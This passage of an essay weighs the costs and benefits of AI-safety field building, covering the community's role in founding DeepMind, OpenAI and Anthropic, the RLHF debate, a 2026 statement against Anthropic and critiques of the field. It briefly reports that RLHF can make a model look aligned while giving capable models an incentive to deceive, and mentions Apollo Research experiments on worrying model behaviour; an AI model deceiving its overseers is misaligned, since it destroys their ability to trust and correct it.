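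His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, found the plan uncomfortably close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Alignment research requires the same skills as making models more powerful, such as writing code, running experiments and judging the results. A graduate who builds a system that can do alignment research has probably built one that can do capabilities research too, and the company decides how much computing power each kind of research gets.

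## Should the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count against capacity building?

An assessment of everything that people worried about AI risk have done should include their part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Helping to start a leading AI company could easily matter more than a few hundred careers, but the break-even rule leaves it out because the rule counts only a programme's own graduates. The foundings are much weaker evidence about today's courses and fellowships, since MATS and BlueDot didn't exist when DeepMind and OpenAI began.

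### What the AI-risk community gave each company

When DeepMind started in London in 2010, Shane Legg, one of its three founders, already thought advanced AI could be very dangerous. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's research institute ran, and Thiel's fund became one of the company's first large backers. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had come to worry about AI through reading Yudkowsky, also invested.

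Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, before they launched OpenAI with several others in December 2015. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.) In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy at the time.

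Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI may kill everyone, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know.

Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), all seven founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI to build a company that more clearly put safety first. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, with participation from Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures. Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022, which raised $580 million.

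Capacity building later supplied some of these companies' staff. Nanda and Gabriel Wu are among the people who told their stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Nanda took a job at Anthropic after his year of internships, and Wu joined OpenAI after running Harvard's AI safety group.

### Would the companies have existed anyway?

Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after OpenAI opened, so it can't have caused the founding, and OpenAI's other backers had already pledged $1 billion. The early money for DeepMind probably mattered more, because few investors in 2010 would have paid anyone to build AGI. By 2021 more investors were willing, and Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day. They could surely have raised money from someone else, though perhaps from people who cared less about safety.

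The founders' motives would have been harder to replace than their money. Altman wanted to build AGI before Google did, and Amodei wanted to build it more carefully than OpenAI. Without worry about AI risk, each would have had one less reason to start a company. But both were able and ambitious, and might have gone into AI anyway for the money or the science.

Habryka has made the strongest claims about the community's responsibility. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he and his colleague Ben Pace explained why they were closing a Berkeley office for people working on existential risk. Habryka wrote that the community had played a "pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies and had probably brought powerful AI a good deal closer. He said he would feel better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain.

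These are the impressions of Habryka, who knew many of the people involved, and he offered no evidence about what would have happened otherwise. He had also noticed that people worried about AGI were responsible for a very large share of the progress towards it. He suggested another explanation but thought it somewhat less likely: the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, and they might have been just as productive if they had never heard of AI risk.

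Much of the progress in AI had nothing to do with the AI-risk community. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe. Without the AI-risk community, powerful AI would probably have come somewhat later, perhaps by a few years, but nobody has made a careful estimate.

An estimate of the harm from founding these three companies should not count the same harm more than once. OpenAI was partly a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic was a response to OpenAI. If OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and Anthropic would not have existed without OpenAI, then the harm from founding DeepMind already includes any harm the other two have done.

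### Counting costs and benefits by the same rule

In the March 2026 exchange, the commenter who raised the foundings called them the result of capacity building "loosely construed". Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms that loosely must count the benefits just as loosely. The benefits he named included the community's long public record of worrying about these problems for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm of speeding up AI, though he didn't rule out that the net effect was negative.

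Bergal thinks a world without the movement would be worse off overall, because it would face the same risks with less awareness of them and less time to usefully prepare. She doubts that slower progress would have added much time for improvements that help with catastrophic risks.

You can see where they differ by writing the total as

*B* + *d* − *t* × *w*.

Here *B* is the value of the movement's warnings, research and people, *t* is the number of years by which the foundings brought powerful AI forward, and *w* is the value of one more year before it arrives. The value of having these companies in the lead instead of whoever would have led without them is *d*, which can be negative.

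Nobody in the exchange gave numbers, so these are invented. Let *B* be 10 and *d* be 0. If the foundings took away three years and each year was worth 5, the total is −5. If they took away one year and it was worth 2, because hardly anyone would have used it to prepare, the total is 8. Two people can therefore agree on every historical fact about Thiel, Tallinn and Altman and still disagree about whether the total is positive or negative.

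Bergal's view that *w* is low has some merit. Most politicians and journalists ignored AI risk until they could talk to a capable chatbot, so they might have done nothing about it with an extra year in the 2010s. But the few researchers who took the risk seriously could still have used the time.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is. One reader of the 2023 messages had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and concluded that Habryka's and Pace's impact had been massively positive. Another objected that even if the problem is easier, it doesn't follow that any particular organisation helped to solve it. A third suggested that if ordinary experimental research can solve alignment, bringing in more researchers does more good than the acceleration does harm, but if alignment is very hard, they add little safety and still speed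 up AI.

The value of *B* is also less certain than Habryka's argument suggests. Once AI could write essays and computer programs, many scientists would have started to worry about it without LessWrong. *B* should include only the warnings and research that wouldn't have happened without the community, just as *t* should include only the acceleration that wouldn't have. The community's share of the credit can still differ between the two. It clearly did more to create AI safety research than to create DeepMind, which had able founders with plans of their own.

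As for *d*, one argument in the companies' favour is that their staff would otherwise work at Google or Meta, which have much less of a safety culture. This argument is more persuasive for Anthropic than for DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014.

Habryka's rule is a test of whether the whole movement was worth having. Donors usually face a different question, because they can fund some parts of a movement and not others. If Yudkowsky's institute could have published the same warnings without putting DeepMind's founders in touch with an investor, the world might have had most of *B* with a smaller *t*. That wouldn't have removed all the harm, though, because Altman and Musk found some of their reasons for starting OpenAI in a book about the dangers of AI. In 2022 Habryka thought that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to get people excited about AGI and eager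 to race towards it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that harm comes mostly from recruiting and that public discussion is safe.

The sums now going into AI support Bergal's view that future capacity building will speed up AI development much less than past capacity building did. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. That is more than 500 times what her team gave away in 2025. Thiel's money could make a difference to AGI research in 2010 because there was so little AGI research then. A grant of the same size would make almost no difference to the speed of AI development today, so you can believe the record is terrible and still favour funding the next student group.

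### The case of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test because it began as safety work. People compare pairs of a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy to recognise. His co-authors included Legg from DeepMind, and Amodei and Tom Brown, who both later co-founded Anthropic.

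Five years later OpenAI applied RLHF to language models. Its researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained with the same method, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion.

Christiano defended his work that same week. He argued that RLHF was the simplest method that might work, and that researchers had to try it before they could develop better ways of supervising AI systems. He thought it had a fairly small effect on the speed of AI development, because others would soon have found ways to make language models useful. He also argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, so progress would have been slower for a while and then more sudden. But he didn't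 think RLHF research was good by definition, and said alignment research should address real alignment problems.

Habryka disagreed in a reply, which he summarised in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. He guessed that the main obstacle to investment had been the difficulty of turning language models into products, and that RLHF had helped to remove it. He thought this caused a huge increase in investment and possibly an arms race between Microsoft and Google. A few months earlier, he had also warned that RLHF can make a model seem aligned when it isn't, so people may take the alignment problem less seriously, and that it gives more capable models a strong incentive to deceive.

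Christiano and Habryka disagree mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. OpenAI's experiments partly support Christiano, because training a model on example answers written by people also made it more useful, though less so than RLHF did. A company could have built a decent chatbot with that training alone. It might have been worse and arrived some months later, and Habryka argues that a few months of extra excitement brought in a great deal of money.

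But ChatGPT also made a lot of people worry about AI. Six months after its release, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If RLHF is blamed for the investment, it should also get some credit for this concern about risk.

This dispute took place in January 2023. More recent comments, such as Kidd's, have mostly agreed with Habryka that RLHF helped AI companies make money. Others now have the same worry about interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. None of this shows that RLHF did more harm than good, which depends on *w* and on how much safer it has made the models people use.

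### When a few cases decide the total

People in effective altruism often say that the best projects do hundreds or thousands of times as much good as typical ones, a pattern called a heavy-tailed distribution. In a paper on counterproductive altruism, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea accept this but argue that the usual reasons for believing it also support a heavy tail of harm.

One of their reasons is that a project's effect is the product of many factors. Suppose these are how many people it reaches, how much each of them changes and how powerful they become. If each factor can vary tenfold, the largest effect is a thousand times the smallest. When a project pushes people in the wrong direction, the same factors multiply the harm.

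They also point out that a project can crowd out a better one. Suppose you set up the main organisation working on some enormous problem. If nobody else would have done it, you may do a great deal of good. But if you deter someone more competent who was about to start, and then fail, the loss is as large as the good you would have done by succeeding.

You can't judge a kind of project by its best example, or even by a fair-sized sample. Imagine 1,000 programmes, of which 999 do one unit of good each and the last does 2,000 units of harm. An evaluator who picks 50 of them at random has a 95% chance of missing the harmful one and reporting that every programme was a success.

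Their argument shows that huge harms are possible, but not that they are as common as huge benefits. People trying to do good presumably do good more often than harm. One reply is that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to do good, and people who share their concerns disagree about whether they did. The flat results of Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey are some evidence against extreme differences in benefits, but the survey couldn't have detected a large harm to people outside the field.

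FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest example of such a harm. When Bankman-Fried was a student, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, suggested to him that he could do a lot of good by earning money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried became a billionaire and one of the movement's biggest donors. In November 2022 FTX collapsed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

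That lunch was much the same kind of capacity building as the call that helped to change Nanda's career. Anyone evaluating career conversations in 2021 would have found nothing wrong with it and might well have called it the most successful one ever. Seven of the 329 people in Bergal's 2023 survey still listed FTX's foundation among the four biggest influences on their careers.

Bergal's positive verdict already allows for FTX. Habryka thought FTX was unusual in its size but not in its causes. In 2023 he blamed the wider community's somewhat deceptive relationship to the world and its readiness to pursue aggressive plans based on naive consequentialism, which roughly means doing whatever seems to have the best results and ignoring ordinary rules. If he is right, more cases like FTX are likely, and an estimate of the value of capacity building should allow for them. FTX is weaker evidence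 about the future if it failed because of one unusually dishonest man.

Even in this case, the net effect is hard to judge. Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic helped the company grow, and FTX's administrators later sold the shares for over $1.3 billion to help repay his victims.

### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI systems while warning about them, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Like Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety is a product of the AI-risk movement, and it has field-building projects of its own.

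To support the statement, the center pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures weren't good enough. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the center also alleged that the company had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

Many of the people who signed have spent years on AI risk, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of several PauseAI groups, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which used to run the Singularity Summit. But Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, also signed. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) points out that Verdon is afraid Anthropic will get safety rules imposed on everyone else, so his signature is no evidence that Anthropic has made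 AI more dangerous.

The views of the people who didn't sign are also hard to judge. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with it but were afraid of losing relationships or funding. The statement shows that a large part of the AI-risk community has turned against a company it helped to create, but not how large that part is or how many signatories wish Anthropic had never existed.

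Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and it doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly since. The next day, Amodei promised at the Nasdaq that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. In a September essay quoted by The Straits Times, he had already defended the company's general approach, writing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He said that a commercially successful company could start a "race to the top" on safety.

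In the formula, Amodei is claiming that *d* is positive, and he has some evidence. In October he said that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by delaying its Mythos models because people might use them for hacking. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the evaluation group METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still make all of them go faster, in which case both *d* and *t* go up.

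In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than their competitors has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the situation that forces the choice on them. He doesn't claim to know whether building it is right. By this standard, being the most careful company in the race isn't enough, and a fair assessment of Anthropic would also look at what it has done to slow the race down.

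Anthropic may also pay for a lot of future safety work. One reader of Bergal's post expected donors from Anthropic to make far more money available for AI safety very soon. If they do, anyone who counts Anthropic's founding as a harm of capacity building will also have to count whatever good that money does as a benefit.

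## How can one programme undo what another has achieved?

Two programmes can each do good on their own and still do less together than one of them would alone. In the invented case of the northern and southern summer schools (A and B), A alone does 10 units of good, B alone does 4, and the two together do 8. If neither affected the other, the total would be 14, so their interaction effect is −6.

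Whether B is worth funding therefore depends on what already exists. B does 4 units of good if A isn't running, but adding it to A reduces the total good by 2 units.

You might instead want to divide the credit for the 8 units. Game theorists often use a rule called the Shapley value: work out what each programme adds in every order in which the programmes could have arrived, then take the average. A adds 10 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it gets 7. For B, the calculation is

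½ × 4 + ½ × (8 − 10) = 1.

So B gets positive credit, even though closing it would raise the total by 2. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share praise, but a donor deciding whether to add B to A should use B's marginal effect of −2. Habryka's claim is also about what some programmes do to the achievements of others, so he could object to a programme with a positive Shapley value.

You can't tell from the arithmetic who is to blame for the loss. B's graduates might be embarrassing A's, or A's staff might be refusing to work with B's. People in AI safety make both kinds of accusation. In the March 2026 exchange, Habryka didn't explain how the undermining works, but he and others have described several ways it could happen.

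### Spending a shared reputation

Habryka's list of the movement's achievements included its public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and its role as a source of guidance. He brought up undermining immediately afterwards, so he may have meant that some programmes damage that reputation. He didn't say so, and the steps below are an inference.

People who have warned about AI for years with nothing to gain are worth listening to. But if fellowship graduates with well-paid jobs at AI companies also call themselves AI safety people, as in the summer-school example, a legislator can't easily tell who has a financial interest, so she trusts all of them less.

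The ties are certainly there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which funders, charities and company researchers often share offices, friends and partners. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a founder and several researchers from frontier companies, and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handle these connections in good faith, but the article concludes that they at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

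None of this shows that the ties make anyone listen less. Some academics distrusted the field for other reasons. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A programme that places graduates in respected institutions might reduce that kind of distrust.

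Ties to companies can even make the warnings more believable. Gabriel Alfour, who designed a campaign to persuade British lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction, says the evidence he shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which the heads of AI companies signed. People tend to believe a warning that goes against the interests of the person giving it. A company can therefore add to the field's credibility when its chief executive admits the danger and reduce it when its staff play the danger down.

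### Who employs the experts

Habryka has been more explicit about incentives. After he published *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), a reader asked him who or what he thought might take control of the movement. He answered that over half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier AI companies. As a result, he thinks, the incentives those companies face strongly influence the field's general sense of how hard alignment is and whether the world is on track to build superintelligent AI safely.

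One programme can undo another's work without anyone lying. A company building powerful AI benefits if its staff, investors and regulators believe it can make the technology safe. It hires many of the best safety researchers, who spend their days among optimistic colleagues. These researchers then mentor fellows, advise charities and talk to journalists, and newcomers learn from them which views are considered sensible. If a fellowship sends its best graduates to these companies, anyone outside who thinks the danger is greater has to argue against more of the field's leading experts.

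Companies also influence what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who look for unflattering implications. He said this affects which projects people are willing to start, since few want to spend months on a paper they may not be able to release. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI will be than about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they show how internal review could give outsiders an overly positive picture.

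Habryka's figure of over half is hard to check because he didn't say how he weighted talent. A plain headcount gives a much lower number. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 people worked full time on technical AI safety, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Those four companies therefore had 90 of the 604, or 15%. For these 90 to have half the talent, each would have to count as much as 5.7 of the other 514 people.

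The company figures are probably too low. They are estimates based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and commenters on the post thought they missed people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the companies had 180 safety researchers, each would need to count for only 2.9 outsiders. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 at the companies, each would need to count for 1.7 outsiders.

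So Habryka could be right, particularly since the companies can outbid almost everyone else for the researchers they want. But the figure of half is his guess, and his argument doesn't depend on its being exact. If the companies employed a quarter of the field, and that quarter included most of the people others admire, they would still have a lot of influence on what everyone else believes.

It is harder to show that the jobs cause the beliefs. People who already think alignment is manageable are more likely to want to work at an AI company, and employees may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. The companies' interests also partly overlap with everyone else's, since no company wants its chatbot to help someone make a biological weapon.

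Habryka suggested that the world might be better off if several existing fields studied the dangers of AI separately, instead of one "AI safety" field with a shared outlook. He accepts that they would probably reason less well about AI and use less suitable tools, but thinks it would be much harder for anyone to hijack all of them. That could be a good trade, though it could also mean that nobody does the research well for years.

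### Growing faster than anyone can govern

*Do not conquer what you cannot defend* gives a more general reason why success can be dangerous. In one of Habryka's stories, a great scientist makes progress on some of the hardest questions of her day, and students, professors and company researchers flock to the new field. Each newcomer adds to the field's ability to solve problems, but not to its ability to resist academic incentives. Some publish flashy results on easier, related questions, others copy them, and the founder doesn't think it is her job to stop them. Twenty years later, the original problems are still unsolved.

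In another story, an advocate wins legal protection for a persecuted group. Once her movement has most of what it wanted, she has no compelling new vision to offer, and the press starts talking to leaders with more extreme views. She supports them in public because she can't risk making enemies in her own movement. Ten years later, the movement does more harm than the discrimination it set out to end.

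Habryka fears that he and his colleagues have done something similar. When he considers quitting, his friends compare the present movement with a world in which nobody works on AI risk. He thinks the real alternative might be small, confused groups that would achieve less but wouldn't all fail together and would be less tempting to someone looking for money or power. He says effective altruism in particular has had high turnover among its leaders while continually offering resources to whoever gains influence in it.

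If he is right, a fellowship could harm the field even if every graduate is competent and well-meaning. Each cohort adds people whom someone has to guide, correct and occasionally throw out, but a fellowship doesn't produce anyone with the authority to do that.

One commenter objected that, historically, outsiders have usually found it easier to take over badly organised groups. The conquistadors exploited quarrels among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian empire paid Greek cities to fight one another. On this view, AI safety needs more coordination, and capacity building could provide it.

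Habryka largely agreed about coordination. He complains that AI safety is a loose social movement that takes its direction from a general mood and from whoever has the most prestige at the time. He thinks such a movement attracts resources well but protects them badly. He would be happier if it had formal membership, or something like courts or journals, and also if it had gathered fewer resources. The next day he published a sequel, *Democracy is worth it*, to argue for the opposite side, because readers had understandably taken the first essay for a general warning against gaining power.

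Another reader pointed out that something can decay and still have been worth building. Rome fell, but many people lived better lives during its long peace. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only permanent achievements count, but it doesn't address Habryka's main worry, that a powerful institution can destroy more when it goes wrong than it ever added.

There may also be too little time for slow decay to matter. One commenter expected the critical period for AI to last five years at most, so institutions would not need to stay honest for decades. Habryka's median estimate is about seven years until truly transformative AI, with a good chance of much longer. But seven years can be enough for decay to matter, since OpenAI took about that long to go from its founding to releasing ChatGPT.

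Habryka invented some of his stories and chose the historical ones, so they explain how growth can ruin a movement but don't show how often it does. He also applies the warning to his own work on LessWrong. He doesn't think the site is easy to defend, and he would be surprised if it still had roughly the culture he wants in ten years. If he is right, a site that helps people reach accurate beliefs today could later make their beliefs less accurate, after its reputation has led people to trust it.

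### Backlash

Sometimes people outside the field do the damage in response to something people inside it did. In July 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and recruiting students. Much capacity building would fit that list.

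Ngo thinks that everyone who wants to get something done seeks power to some extent, but that AI safety does so more than most advocacy groups because its members care a lot about results, feel that time is short and concentrate on elites. Outsiders can't check their motives, so they look at how much power the group is gaining and push back. His examples of this pushback are conspiratorial journalism, criticism of billionaire donors, and an accelerationist movement that defends open-source AI.

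Suppose a safety charity has spent five years getting to know congressional staff. A new programme then places 50 graduates in congressional offices within a year, and a journalist discovers that a single donor paid for all of them. Offices that used to welcome the charity stop returning its calls, although it had nothing to do with the programme.

Ngo's best real example is the accelerationists, a group of anonymous Twitter users who became an organised political force. He thinks hostility to open-source AI from safety people was perhaps the biggest reason they did. He had also met several libertarians who moved towards the accelerationists because they opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI. A commenter replied that accelerationists and safety people would have clashed anyway, because only the accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. That is probably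 true, but a movement grows faster when it has an enemy, so Ngo could still be right about the scale of the conflict.

Other commenters doubted that the world objects to power as such. The Gates Foundation is rich and lobbies governments, and Harvard and Goldman Sachs recruit far more elite students than effective altruism does. One critic thought people were reacting to specific things, such as FTX's crimes, and to the fear that AI safety groups might disempower everyone else. Ngo replied that the Gates Foundation mostly avoids political fights, and that Gates is still the subject of conspiracy theories.

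If the critic is right, a programme can grow without provoking much backlash as long as it behaves well and explains what it is doing. That would support Bergal's view that a programme's effects depend largely on who runs it. If Ngo is right, even a well-run programme adds to the backlash by being large.

Ngo's readers also pointed out that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety charity and would probably benefit if the safety community had less influence. He added a note about his employer. Ngo's argument might be correct whoever makes it, but Habryka would say that people's jobs affect which arguments occur to them.

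Some political backlash is unavoidable. Environmentalists make polluters pay for the damage they cause, and polluters object to paying. A later review called Ngo's post basically irrelevant, because in the United States almost any prominent issue becomes polarised unless the electoral system changes. If that is right, any serious attempt to regulate AI would have provoked most of the hostility, and it would be unfair to blame recruiting for it.

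Ngo and Habryka also disagreed about whether one group should suffer for another's behaviour. Habryka said that Lightcone isn't very power-seeking and doesn't belong to the same power base as most effective altruist AI groups in Berkeley. As evidence, he said that Open Philanthropy wasn't allowed to fund it. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling an atheist that he has nothing to do with the Baptists, when outsiders hardly notice the differences that seem huge to the people involved.

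The reason for the funding ban supports Ngo's argument. Another commenter understood that Good Ventures had ruled out grants for "rationalist community building" because Moskovitz didn't believe in the work and felt that funding it hurt his reputation. So at least one very large donor has acted on the idea that some capacity building damages the rest, and he counted Habryka's organisation among the harmful kind.

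### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Safety research can also make other safety research less useful. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or easy to overlook. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see a serious unsolved problem with it. Once researchers have solved the legible problems, leaders release the system, even if the illegible ones remain.

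Suppose a visible problem and a hidden one will each take ten years to solve. A new fellowship trains so many people to work on the visible problem that they solve it in five. Companies then release their systems while the researchers working on the hidden problem are only halfway through. Everyone from the fellowship worked on safety and succeeded, but they took away five years that the other researchers needed. Dai has thus given a reason why *v* in the break-even rule could be negative for some safety researchers.

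One of his examples of a visible problem is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate because most people won't recognise the examples as problems. One commenter's example was gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society even though AI systems do as they are told.

Dai had the idea while trying to understand why he felt bad about apparently good news. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was going to work at an AI company. Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but he concluded that he actually wanted people to work on hidden problems, above all by making them visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. A reader suggested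 that Carlsmith could make such problems visible to Anthropic's employees, and Dai hoped he would.

The argument depends on leaders holding back when they see a problem, and several commenters doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If companies release their systems anyway, solving a visible problem makes those systems safer without bringing the release forward. But leaders do sometimes wait, as Anthropic did when it delayed its Mythos models because of hacking. That delay lasted months, which suggests that Dai's effect is real but smaller than in the ten-year example. Dai replied to the doubters that his argument still applies to whichever problems would hold up a release.

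Dai also anticipated a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones, just as supervising today's models teaches them something about supervising much stronger ones. He responded by asking whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The researcher John Wentworth was suspicious of the argument for a different reason. It has the form "if we improve things, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve things", and an argument of that form would count against almost any improvement. He worries more that the methods people use on visible problems make the hidden ones worse, and RLHF is his main example.

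How much a fellowship helps solve a problem or speeds up a product's release depends on what the companies would have done without it. A company that can't sell its product until a visible problem is fixed has a strong reason to pay for the work. If it would have found the researchers anyway, the fellowship has had little effect on either the solution or the release date.

### The campaigners' complaint

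Ngo worried that AI safety was pushing too hard for power, but Alfour thinks its cautious insiders have pushed far too little in public and have kept money and people away from those who would do more. He designed the main campaign of ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), he argues that for ten years the community has kept finding alternatives to telling politicians and the public plainly that AI could kill everyone.

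An investor can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety team or an organisation that tests models. A policy expert can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to policymakers, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour accepts that you can defend each choice intellectually, but he thinks that together they caused the public and politicians to hear about the danger ten years late.

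When he was raising money, people repeatedly asked him why he didn't run or fund a less problematic project. Experts told him that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction and that he should talk about current issues instead. He says ControlAI's results proved them wrong. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Early on, one in three of the lawmakers it met agreed to support the campaign, according to *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*.

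A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 seemed to be members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish parliaments. The 112 had supported a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, which also asked the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The critic found that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, which suggests that it isn't hard to get about that many to sign something critical of AI. He also looked up five of the 35 and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

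Alfour answered that he was only trying to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, and 35 MPs are enough for that. His larger complaint is that the insiders' projects don't work and have used up resources that his kind of campaign needed. To support it, he would have to show that his approach achieves more than theirs, which he can't do by counting signatures.

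There is some further evidence in his favour, mostly from his allies. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza co-wrote, ranks the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient that its authors found in recent British politics. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff, as they acknowledge. By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort in Westminster, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

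The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted to stop the development of superintelligence. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Agreement in principle may not achieve much either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while the government's own AI bill has stalled.

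Even if the campaign is now a great success, insiders may not have wasted ten years. Most politicians ignored AI risk before ChatGPT, so the insiders may have been right at first and then slow to change their minds.

Insiders have also helped the campaigners. In the speech the critic found, Lake spoke at length about experiments by Apollo Research in which AI models had behaved in worrying ways. Apollo is the kind of testing organisation that Alfour describes as a distraction, and its founder says it wouldn't exist without MATS. So MATS, a fellowship for technical researchers, helped supply a politician with his evidence. The interaction effect between MATS and ControlAI could well be positive, even if they sometimes compete for the same donors.

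Habryka and Alfour both think that AI companies have too much influence on the field, but in the same discussion they disagreed about ControlAI's earlier campaign about deepfakes. Habryka called the campaign misleading. He said it exaggerated the problem and chose its statistics selectively, and he guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said the full arguments were in a report behind the campaign page. If Habryka is right, an open campaign can damage the field's reputation for honesty as easily as a job at an AI company can.

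### Opposition, competition, reputation and capture

The accusations involve four kinds of damage, which differ in how much there is to lose and in who could prevent it.

Direct opposition means that one group works against what another is trying to do, for example if former fellows at an AI company lobbied against a bill that safety campaigners had spent years preparing. It is fairly easy to find, because lobbying leaves letters and records of meetings. It isn't always bad, since the bill might be a poor one.

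Competition for people and money does harm only when they are scarce. A grant to a fellowship takes money from ControlAI only if the donor would otherwise have given it to ControlAI. Competition for money should do less harm if Anthropic's employees donate as much as people expect. Competition for senior staff could still do harm, because they are hard to find however much money there is.

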